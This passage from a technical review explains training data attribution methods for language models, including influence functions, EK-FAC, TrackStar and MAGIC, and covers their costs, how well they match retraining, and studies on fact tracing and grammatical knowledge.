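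Liu and colleagues divide a training passage's score among its token positions. In one example, the query was the word *shrimp* following *feeds on caridean* in a sentence about the plain maskray, a stingray, and the training passage described the animal's diet. With plain gradient dot products, the highest-scoring positions included the end of *hunts* and two occurrences of *of*. K-FAC and EK-FAC concentrated the score on *of caridean*, a much more sensible result. This example is only an illustration, since nobody removed those tokens and retrained the model.

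A position's score also doesn't quite correspond to a single training example, meaning a context and its next token. In the lower layers, the gradient at a position includes the losses on later tokens, because attention lets later predictions draw on earlier positions. MAGIC can avoid this mixing by giving each token's loss its own weight. Quirke and colleagues used it this way on a 7-billion-parameter model to find which of 130 million tokens had contributed to its knowledge of biology with possible uses in weapons. They limited the computation by training only a small set of added parameters, known as a LoRA adapter.

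### What each method costs

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same task. They trained each model for 16 steps on 512 short pieces of text and then scored all the pieces for 64 queries on one B200 processor. The times below exclude training. The EK-FAC times come from dattri-LLM and the others from Bergson. A dash means the benchmark did not include the method.

| Method | What it needs saved | Main work for a new query | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
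|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer contribution | Final model | One dot product of hidden states per example | – | – | – |
| Influence function with repeated curvature products | Final model | Curvature products, then every training gradient | – | – | – |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | Gradient comparisons at each checkpoint | – | – | – |
| Data Shapley in one run | Nothing, but queries chosen before training | A new training run | – | – | – |
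| EK-FAC, full size | Final model and curvature matrices for each layer | Curvature correction, then every training gradient | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed | Final model and small curvature matrices | Same, with short gradients | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |
| TrackStar | Final model, Adam's averages, compressed gradients | Search of the stored gradients | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment of training | Approximate backward pass through the segments | 846 s | 28,026 s | Out of disk space |
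| MAGIC | Starting parameters, data order, saved training states | Backward pass through the whole run | 1,265 s | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| Two-way gradient method | Final model and one curvature value per parameter | 20 training steps, then two passes over the data | – | – | – |

Running time depends almost as much on the software as on the method. Full-size EK-FAC took 17 seconds on GPT-2 in dattri-LLM and 171 seconds in Bergson. Liu and colleagues built dattri-LLM and also ran the comparison, so the ratio may shrink once someone else tunes the settings.

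At larger scales, compression lets the curvature correction add little computing time. On a 110-billion-parameter model and four H200 processors, dattri-LLM handled 6.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second with gradient dot products and 5.6 with compressed EK-FAC. At the slower rate, a trillion-token pretraining corpus would take about 11 years, or four days on 4,000 processors if speed increased in proportion to the number of processors.

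Missing files can rule out a method even when there is enough computing power. Quirke and colleagues recommend getting as close to MAGIC as the budget allows, but the developers of Llama and Qwen released only the final parameters of their models. For those models, outsiders can apply MAGIC and SOURCE to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training.

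## Do the scores predict what happens when examples are removed?

The most direct check on a set of scores is to remove training examples, train again, and compare the change in the prediction with the change the scores implied. Removing a single example rarely has a measurable effect, so researchers usually remove many at once. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ran the test as follows:

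1. Draw 300 random subsets, each with 1 percent of the training examples.
2. For each subset, train the model without it and measure how much the loss on the query changes.
3. Add up the estimated leave-one-out effects of the examples in the subset to get the predicted change.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 300 predicted and the 300 observed changes, and average it over the queries.

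The result is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It is 1 if the scores rank the subsets correctly and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

### The test by hand

The earlier model with four examples and two tokens is small enough to work through. Three of its examples have the hidden state (1, 0), with next tokens A, A and B, and the fourth has the hidden state (0, 1) and the next token B. We want to predict A's logit in the context (1, 0), which starts at 0.20. There are six ways to remove two examples, but the two A examples are identical, so there are only four distinct results. As before, each remaining example keeps its weight of 1/4 in the average.

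| Examples removed | Change from subtracting their contributions | Sum of their true leave-one-out effects | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A examples | −0.81 | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| One A example and (1, 0) → B | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| One A example and (0, 1) → B | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Both B examples | +0.61 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

Both ways of predicting the change rank the pairs correctly, so both have a rank correlation of 1, even though subtraction overstates some changes by a factor of two. A faulty method might give the irrelevant example, (0, 1) → B, a contribution of −0.7 instead of 0. It would then predict a rise of 0.29 for the third row, more than for the second, and the correlation over the six pairs would fall to 0.52.

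The first row shows how a sum of individual effects can understate the effect of removing a group. When one A example is missing, the coefficient of the other rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which offsets part of the drop. Nothing offsets it when both are missing, so even a method that estimated every leave-one-out effect perfectly would predict a drop of 0.41, while the actual drop is 0.54. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their library assume such sums are roughly right.

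The LDS rarely tests this assumption where it is weakest. A random 1 percent of a corpus contains both copies of a duplicated sentence only about once in 10,000 draws. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the scores can predict the effect of deleting every passage that states a particular fact.

The test also assesses the full list of scores rather than concentrating on the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the effects of individual examples add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and true changes over random subsets equals the correlation between the full list of scores and the full list of true effects. A method could therefore do well on the list as a whole and still put the wrong ten examples first.

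### Five reasons for a mismatch

Influence functions match retraining well for logistic regression and badly for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

1. Warm start: retraining begins from random parameters, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished model.
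2. Damping: the constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible acts as a penalty on moving far from the finished parameters.
3. Non-convergence: if training stopped early, part of the change from further training has nothing to do with the missing example.
4. Linearization: the formula extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change in weight to a complete removal.
5. Solver error: the software only approximates the product of the inverse curvature and the gradient.

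A model with two parameters, both starting at 0, shows how much the warm start can matter. Training on one example moves the first parameter to 1, and training on another moves the second parameter to 1. If we remove the second example and retrain from the start, the second parameter stays at 0. If we instead continue training the finished model without that example, the second parameter stays at 1, because the remaining example doesn't change it. The influence function also estimates that removing the example has zero effect, because an example's gradient is zero when the model fits it perfectly.

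Bae and colleagues measured each source of the mismatch by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. The first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch in every task. In the only language model they tested, a two-layer Transformer trained on newspaper text, non-convergence contributed the most.

They regard the first three sources as differences between two questions and only the last two as errors. On their account, an influence function approximates the parameters that minimize

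(average divergence from the trained model's predictions) − (1/N) × (loss on the removed example) + (damping / 2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training set close to what they were, the second makes the model worse at the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values.

To test this, they removed 20 handwritten digits from the training set one at a time. For a simple network, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.35 with those of retraining from the finished model, and 0.99 with those of the new objective. For a ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. Unrelated lists of only 20 numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20, but the difference between the new objective's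 correlations and the others is too large to be chance.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation because developers don't train large models to convergence. The interpretation is a reasonable defense of using influence functions to find mislabeled or unusual examples, but not of using them to predict what a model would have been like without some data. That prediction is about retraining, and the new objective rules out most of the ways in which a retrained model could differ.

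### A small effect among noisy runs

The scores match retraining results poorly partly because the results vary randomly between training runs. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing one example changes the average loss by 0.001. To measure that change with a standard error of 0.0005, we would need about 20,000 training runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If we retrained only once per example, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.001 across examples, even scores that exactly equaled the average effects would have a correlation of only about 0.02 with the measured changes.

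Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They argue that a method should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The LDS fits this view if researchers average over several runs, because it then tests predictions of the average change.

The average can miss important effects, though. In a small regression problem studied by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other.

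Their mathematical results are also more favorable to influence functions than the 2022 analysis is. They prove that under long training with shrinking steps, the exact derivative through the training run approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that training settles, but not that the loss has a single lowest point. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training.

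The scores themselves vary between runs too. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed.

Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second part, but fixing the starting parameters and the data order, as MAGIC does, brings it to zero. Most of the high correlations below come from tests with this setup.

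### How accurate are current methods?

Much of the current evidence comes from two more studies. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times, and scored 50 queries with four methods. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test, dropping one example from one training step and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. Their correlations aren't comparable with an LDS for this reason.

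| Study | Model and stage of training | What the researchers removed | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, from scratch | Random 1% | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | Random 1% | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier, from scratch | Random 1% / 5% | MAGIC | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning | Random 1% / 5% | MAGIC | 0.995 / 0.996 |
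| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuning | Random subsets | MAGIC | 0.98 |
| | | | SOURCE | 0.39 |
| | | | EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| | | | TrackStar | 0.18 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, continued pretraining | One example from one step | Formula for AdamW | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| | | | Formula for plain gradient descent | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example from one step | Formula for AdamW | 0.28 to 0.67 |
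| | | | Formula for plain gradient descent | 0.16 to 0.33 |

None of these language models started from random parameters. The closest case to pretraining is Deng and colleagues' GPT-2, where they continued next-token training of an existing model on a small corpus. The near-perfect results for MAGIC on language models all come from fine-tuning with fixed randomness, and two of the three used small datasets. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, was trained on 2,048 chunks of 512 tokens from a collection of simple stories.

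Starting from a pretrained model probably helps with the smoothness that MAGIC requires. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial steps of ordinary training were enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the examples used in those steps get no score. In a full pretraining run, the unscored examples would include some that first shaped the hidden states.

Accuracy also declines as the removed share grows, because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom saw the LDS fall when they removed up to 20 percent of the examples, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.78 in Chen and colleagues' image classifier fits the same pattern. When the removed share is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, MAGIC correctly predicts how large the changes are as well as how they rank. The predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude.

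In the test by Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC's predictions had an ordinary correlation of 0.295 with the results, so they explained only about 9 percent of the variation. This is partly due to the test's design. The retrained models all shared one set of random choices, and a method based only on the finished model can't account for how those choices affected training. Averaging EK-FAC scores over several runs and comparing them with average outcomes would be a fairer test, but it is unlikely to eliminate a shortfall this large.

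Weaker methods remain in use because MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query. Chen and colleagues combined several queries in each pass. On the fine-tuned language model, their best approximation reached an LDS of 0.55 with 100 passes for 500 queries, and 0.39 with 50 passes. Another version, which minimizes the total error in the scores, brought the relative error on images down to 0.16 with 100 passes, but its LDS was only 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, while the LDS counts every query equally.

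Removing the highest-scoring data tests more directly what most users want to know. Quirke and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned partly on biosecurity text. Removing the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent.

### Learning rate and distance from the end

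Deng and colleagues identify two reasons why scores based on the course of training go wrong. The first is that the formulas assume plain gradient descent, while the models are trained with AdamW. In their tests, deriving the formula for AdamW improved the correlation by at least 10 percent and often doubled it.

The second source of error is the straight-line approximation at every step. Each step adds a small error, which is larger when the learning rate is high, and the errors build up during training. With Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate to 0.28 at a rate 12 times higher. With a small image network trained from scratch, it fell from 0.79 at the lowest learning rate to 0.09 at the highest.

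In the image networks, the scores were almost perfect for examples from the last few steps of training and much worse for early ones. The weakness on early examples is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model's general abilities. Deng and colleagues found a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. In small image networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors.

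### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

Developers often want scores so they can change a model's behavior, but the evidence that deleting examples does this is weak. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One supposedly helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character has none.

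Researchers took 2.5 percent of the data from either end of the ranking and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Giving them other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses while keeping the questions unchanged moved the behavior strongly in both directions, and more than rewriting random examples did.

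A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, shows the contrast in numbers. These are a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
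| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave the same result. Counting the supposedly helpful examples twice made the model slightly worse, and counting the supposedly harmful ones twice made it slightly better, the reverse of what the scores predicted.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene even when changing the weights does little. The HarmBench figures partly support this, but rewriting random examples also had a large effect. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting the helpful examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.334, barely below the 0.346 from rewriting random ones. Rewriting also replaces the text whose effect the score was meant to estimate, so its success can't confirm that estimate, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

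Deletion may have failed because EK-FAC's scores are inaccurate, or because many other examples teach the same behavior, so that no small set is responsible for it. Another possible reason is that the scores predict a change in the average log-probability of certain responses, whereas the tests count how often the model refuses. A small shift in probability may leave nearly every answer unchanged.

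### Do different methods agree?

When retraining takes too much compute, it would be some reassurance if several methods ranked the same examples highly. Schoenegger and Roth looked for such agreement by fine-tuning seven base models on each of five tasks and scoring 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. Their 12 methods fall into four families, based on gradients (four methods), internal states (three), text embeddings (two) and shared words (three).

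One task came from DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark by Jiao and colleagues that compares attribution methods by how well they perform in applications. Its fact-tracing data include altered documents that make the right source harder to find. In earlier comparisons of this kind, methods from different families had often performed about equally well, which seemed to conflict with the low correlations between their rankings.

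Schoenegger and Roth therefore measured agreement both by computing correlations between full rankings and by testing whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranked higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression on 80 percent of the pairs. Its only input was the difference between the first method's scores for the two documents. Guessing would be right half the time.

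Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's pairwise choices more than 75 percent of the time. Between families, only the word-based and embedding-based methods exceeded 65 percent. Full rankings agreed much less, even within families. Gradient comparisons with and without a curvature correction predicted each other's pairwise choices well, but had almost no rank correlation on average.

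Schoenegger and Roth say this happens because the curvature correction changes the scores systematically but keeps the information about which of two documents matters more. The arithmetic of their test suggests a more specific reason. A regression with one input and no constant term can only keep or reverse the first method's order. Suppose two methods order 80 percent of pairs the same way for one query and 20 percent the same way for another. Their average rank correlation is about zero, but the regression is right 80 percent of the time for both queries, because it learns to reverse the order for the second.

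High pairwise accuracy with no average correlation therefore suggests that the two rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. This limits the use of a low-compute method as a substitute for a high-compute one. A user would need to know, for every query, whether to keep the low-compute ranking or reverse it, and the regression learned that from the high-compute method's results.

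The pattern of agreement was similar across models, so it probably reflects what each family of methods measures. When Schoenegger and Roth read the top-ranked documents, they found that keyword methods often matched repeated phrases in the prompts. Methods based on gradients and internal states grouped documents by the kind of response, sometimes putting safety refusals together with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. They didn't retrain models with examples removed, so the study can't show which family is more accurate. Two methods from the same family could agree because they make the same mistakes.

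## Do high-scoring examples contain what the model learned?

An example can affect a prediction without stating or showing what the model predicts. Suppose the query is *Paris is in* → *France*. The training sentence *Paris is the capital of France* states the fact, but training on *France won the match*, which doesn't state it, also makes *France* a more likely word. Conversely, if the corpus repeats a fact thousands of times, one more statement of it may have no effect. Importance scores estimate an example's effect on the prediction, so a high-scoring example need not state the fact. People who read a list of high-scoring examples tend to look for statements of the fact and treat anything else as an error.

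### Removing a property and looking for it

To compare effect with content, researchers need queries whose source in the training data they already know. Sindlinger and colleagues constructed such queries in four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and split the corpus into the sentences that have it and all the others.
2. Train a full model on the whole corpus and a filtered model on only the others.
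3. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score training sentences for each of these queries with the full model, and count how many of the ten highest scorers have the property.

They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and one more on Wikipedia. To save computation, they scored a sample of about 5 million sentences.

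Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences, and a model gets it right by giving the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Each fact links two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model counts as having learned a fact if it ranks the right answer above all the alternatives (up to 59) in three different phrasings. Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences.

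A score for *The boy hurt himself* reflects everything about that sentence, including the words *boy* and *hurt*. To isolate the grammatical choice, Sindlinger and colleagues rank training sentences by a difference:

influence contrast = score for the correct sentence − score for the incorrect sentence

For example, with invented scores, a training sentence about a boy's broken arm might get 0.30 for both *The boy hurt himself* and *The boy hurt herself*, so its contrast is 0. The training sentence *He blamed himself* might get 0.12 and 0.02, so its contrast is 0.10. It would rank higher by contrast, even though its score for the correct sentence is lower.

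Someone explaining a real model's output rarely has a matching incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for three of the properties below (existential *there*, wh-islands and facts) but much worse results for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### How often the top ten have the property

Negative polarity items are words such as *anymore* and *ever*, which usually need a negation nearby. The wh-island pairs test whether a question word stays next to its noun. The table gives results for the largest model trained on the mixed text and for the Wikipedia model. The last column uses the best of three scoring methods.

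| Property | Correct / incorrect example | Accuracy, full → filtered model | Queries only the full model gets right | Queries only the filtered model gets right | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential *there* | *There are few cars* / *There are all cars* | 98% → 91% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | *I'm not playing anymore* / *I'm playing anymore* | 86% → 54% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
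| Wh-islands | *Which girls ran?* / *Which ran girls?* | 59% → 45% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexives | *The boy hurt himself* / *The boy hurt herself* | 75% → 50% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, mixed text | *Paris is in France* / *Paris is in Germany* | 19% → 15% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same | 21% → 17% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient comparison was usually the weakest. The methods sometimes differed widely. For wh-islands, K-FAC recovered 50 percent and TrackStar only 15 percent. Even the lower figure for facts is far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1 percent of each corpus.

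The weak results for facts may partly be due to the queries. The filtered Wikipedia model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, even though removing text should only reduce what a model knows. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between answers. For example, without sentences about Warsaw, *Warsaw* no longer competes with *Prague* as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their data in different orders, which alone could change some answers. If such incidental changes caused about as many losses as gains, then about 158 of the 261 lost facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and a good method should not trace them to those sentences. In the table, recovery is generally higher where few queries changed in the unexpected direction. Six rows are too few to prove the connection, but they suggest that some misses are not due to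 the scores.

The labels are imperfect too. Sindlinger and colleagues checked a sample of sentences by hand. Only 62 percent of those their filter had marked as wh-island sentences were correctly marked, and the filter had missed 38 percent of the real ones. Some examples were therefore wrongly counted as hits or misses.

In the largest model, 96 percent of the recovered reflexive sentences contained the same pronoun as the query, and 79 percent of the recovered sentences with negative polarity items contained the same item. These scores seem to depend more on particular words than on their grammatical category.

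### Where keyword search does better

On reflexives, the keyword formula BM25 recovered 100 percent, compared with 30 percent for the best influence method. BM25 matched the best method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else.

BM25's perfect result follows from the setup. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other cancels the shared words and leaves a search for *himself*. Sindlinger and colleagues had defined the removed part as all sentences that contain a reflexive pronoun, so every sentence with *himself* counts as a hit. The influence methods don't search for a word directly. They also left out the word embeddings and the output layer, whose parameters are most closely tied to individual words, and this may have made *himself* harder to find.

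The tie on wh-islands is puzzling because BM25 ignores word order. *Which girls ran?* and *Which ran girls?* contain the same words, so BM25 should score them equally and give every training sentence a contrast of zero. Its hits may only reflect how the software ordered tied sentences.

For facts, subtracting an incorrect sentence's score from the correct sentence's score puts BM25 at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for *Paris is in Germany* from the score for *Paris is in France* leaves only *France*, so a sentence about French cheese can rank as high as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. A comparison between keyword search and influence scores can therefore depend as much on the form of the query as on the methods.

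### Are partial matches errors?

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the target construction still partly matched it. For *The boy hurt himself*, a partial match might be *The boy hurt his knee*. For a negative polarity item, it might be a sentence with a negation but no such item.

Facts had even more partial matches. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 19 percent of the top-ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Some sentences expressed the right relation for different entities, such as the capital of Germany when the query was about France. About 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as *Buenos Aires, October 23.*, and most of these mentioned a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the rescaling of gradients to length 1, which favors very short texts.

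A sentence that mentions only France may affect the model by making *France* a more likely answer to any question about countries. But such sentences are far more common than sentences with both entities, so a noisy method would return many of them by accident. Negations are common too. We can find out whether these sentences mattered by removing them and retraining the model, but not by reading them.

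In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using models with 67 million parameters:

1. Compute EK-FAC scores for every training sentence. The query is a set of up to 500 sentence pairs for one phenomenon, with more weight on pairs where the model's preference for the correct sentence is weak or wrong.
2. Set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that a hand-written filter identifies as containing the phenomenon.
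3. Remove the 60,000 highest scorers among the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.
4. Retrain with the same starting parameters and data order, then test the new model on other sentence pairs.

They compared removing the high-scoring sentences with removing 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less.

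The damage was also specific to the phenomenon whose high-scoring examples were removed. Removing a phenomenon's own high scorers lowered performance on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3. Related phenomena shared more high scorers, with an average overlap of 11.7 percent within a grammatical category and 5.8 percent between categories. Although the method was not given these categories, grouping the phenomena by overlap put subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement and reflexive binding on separate branches, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

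Direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7 percent of the top 60,000 sentences, and never more than 34 percent. The rest shared few words with the queries but had more in common with them in structure. Their BM25 scores, which measure word overlap, were only 15 to 33 percent higher than those of the random sentences. Dai and colleagues also counted how many of a filter's structural conditions each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this count varied, the high-scoring sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

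Much of this "indirect" evidence, however, is quite direct. One query pair contrasts *themselves* with *itself* as the ending of *A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate*. A high-scoring sentence for this phenomenon is *Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves*. Its reflexive agrees with its subject, which is what the query tests. The sentence counts as indirect because the filter also requires a relative clause inside the subject. Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted it as a hit. Similarly, *those products* counts as indirect evidence for agreement between *this* and *sketch* only because *products* is not on the benchmark's word list. Whether a partial match looks like an error therefore depends partly on how narrowly a researcher defines the phenomenon.

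The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had learned the least. On one type of question, they chose the correct sentence only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The test sentences come from templates, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing data may have changed the models' preferences about a template's wording instead of their knowledge of grammar. The experiment also measured the combined effect of 60,000 sentences, so it does not show that any particular sentence mattered.

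Still, this is much stronger evidence than reading a list of examples. In the fine-tuning experiments of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, deleting the same share of the data had weak and unstable effects. The results may differ because a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned in pretraining, whereas Dai and colleagues retrained their model from random parameters.

### Finding the text that states a fact

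Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. Research on it began by treating the examples that state the fact as the right answers. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, started from facts that the pretrained model mT5 could not complete. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that express these facts and kept the facts it then got right. For each fact, the methods had to rank the sentences that express it against about 300 others, including the 100 that BM25 ranked highest and 100 random sentences with the same answer.

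The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked correct sentence over all queries. A query scores 1 if that sentence comes first and 1/4 if it comes fourth. BM25 reached 0.78. TracIn reached 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, and the best model-based method, which combined TracIn with a comparison of internal states, reached 0.68. Giving the same score to every sentence with the right answer yielded 0.15.

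That best result came from checkpoints saved before fine-tuning, when the model did not yet know these facts. TracIn alone also did better with the earlier checkpoints, at 0.62. If the scores showed when the model learned the facts, the fine-tuning checkpoints should have been more informative. The earlier checkpoints may have worked because their gradients reflect similar wording. This would fit with TracIn doing best when it used only the word embeddings.

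Keyword search has an advantage when the query and the source share names. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a second test with invented facts about numbered entities. The same entity could appear as *entity-4* or *IV-entity*, and the relations had several phrasings. On this test, TracIn had a perfect mean reciprocal rank of 1.00, while BM25 had 0.88. Among the top ten sentences, 99.5 percent of TracIn's expressed the fact, compared with 52 percent of BM25's. Because the facts were invented, the model could not already have known them or inferred them from related facts, as it might infer from a sentence about Honolulu that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii.

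Gradient scores can look much better with a short list of candidates than with a full corpus. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. The TrackStar paper repeated the test with 300 distractors per query, and TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40. That fell to 0.001 when TRAK had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the TrackStar paper, distinguishes whether a passage entails a fact, meaning that it logically supports it, from whether the passage influences the model. Earlier comparisons had merged these two questions. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each of 5,415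 facts. Gecko, in the table, is a separate text-embedding model that ranks passages by similarity of meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia sentences: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia sentences: change in probability | Pretraining corpus: mean reciprocal rank | Pretraining corpus: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
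| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 is better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact. But the text TrackStar chose changed the model's answers more than BM25's choices did, and more even than sentences that state the fact.

The influence measure favors gradient scores, though, because it records the effect of one more training step, which is what comparing gradients at the final checkpoint predicts. Another step on the original source may also change little, because the model has already learned from it. The table is good evidence that entailment and present influence differ, but it does not show which passages the model learned the fact from.

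TrackStar's lists contain several kinds of passage that do not state the fact. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in the corpus, almost 40 percent of the top ten passages entailed the answer, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one entity's name. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have predicted the city from the nationality that the first name suggests. For the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could infer the answer. But the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit advertised a podcast about 1990s nostalgia and looks like noise.

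Such lists can also help explain a model's wrong answers. TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5 percent of the 1,592 facts that the model got wrong. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the benchmark listed *comedian* as Ricky Gervais's job, but the model predicted *actor*.

A controlled test of whether a method can find the source of a model's response needs facts that exist nowhere else. In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things, then added them to the training of nine open-weight models. For each response, a method had to find the article that supported it. The candidates included "anti-documents", which cover the same topic as an article but leave out the facts needed for the answer, so matching the topic is not enough.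 Some questions were asked plainly, and others were disguised using techniques from attempts to get around a model's safety training.

The best of seven search baselines placed the true source in its top ten 35 percent of the time. A ranker that the researchers trained on known pairs of responses and articles, with anti-documents as wrong answers, raised this to 52 percent. It did better in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type. *DataDignity* counts an article as correct if it supports the answer, so a high rank does not estimate what would happen if someone removed the article. Removing the supporting article for an invented fact should usually change the answer, because the model had nowhere else to learn the fact, but this need not be true for facts that appear throughout a corpus.

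### Procedures behind worked answers

Some answers may have no single source in the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems that asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or the solution of a linear equation. The researchers then used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, 2.5 billion tokens in total, for their influence on each of the models' answers, including the written working.

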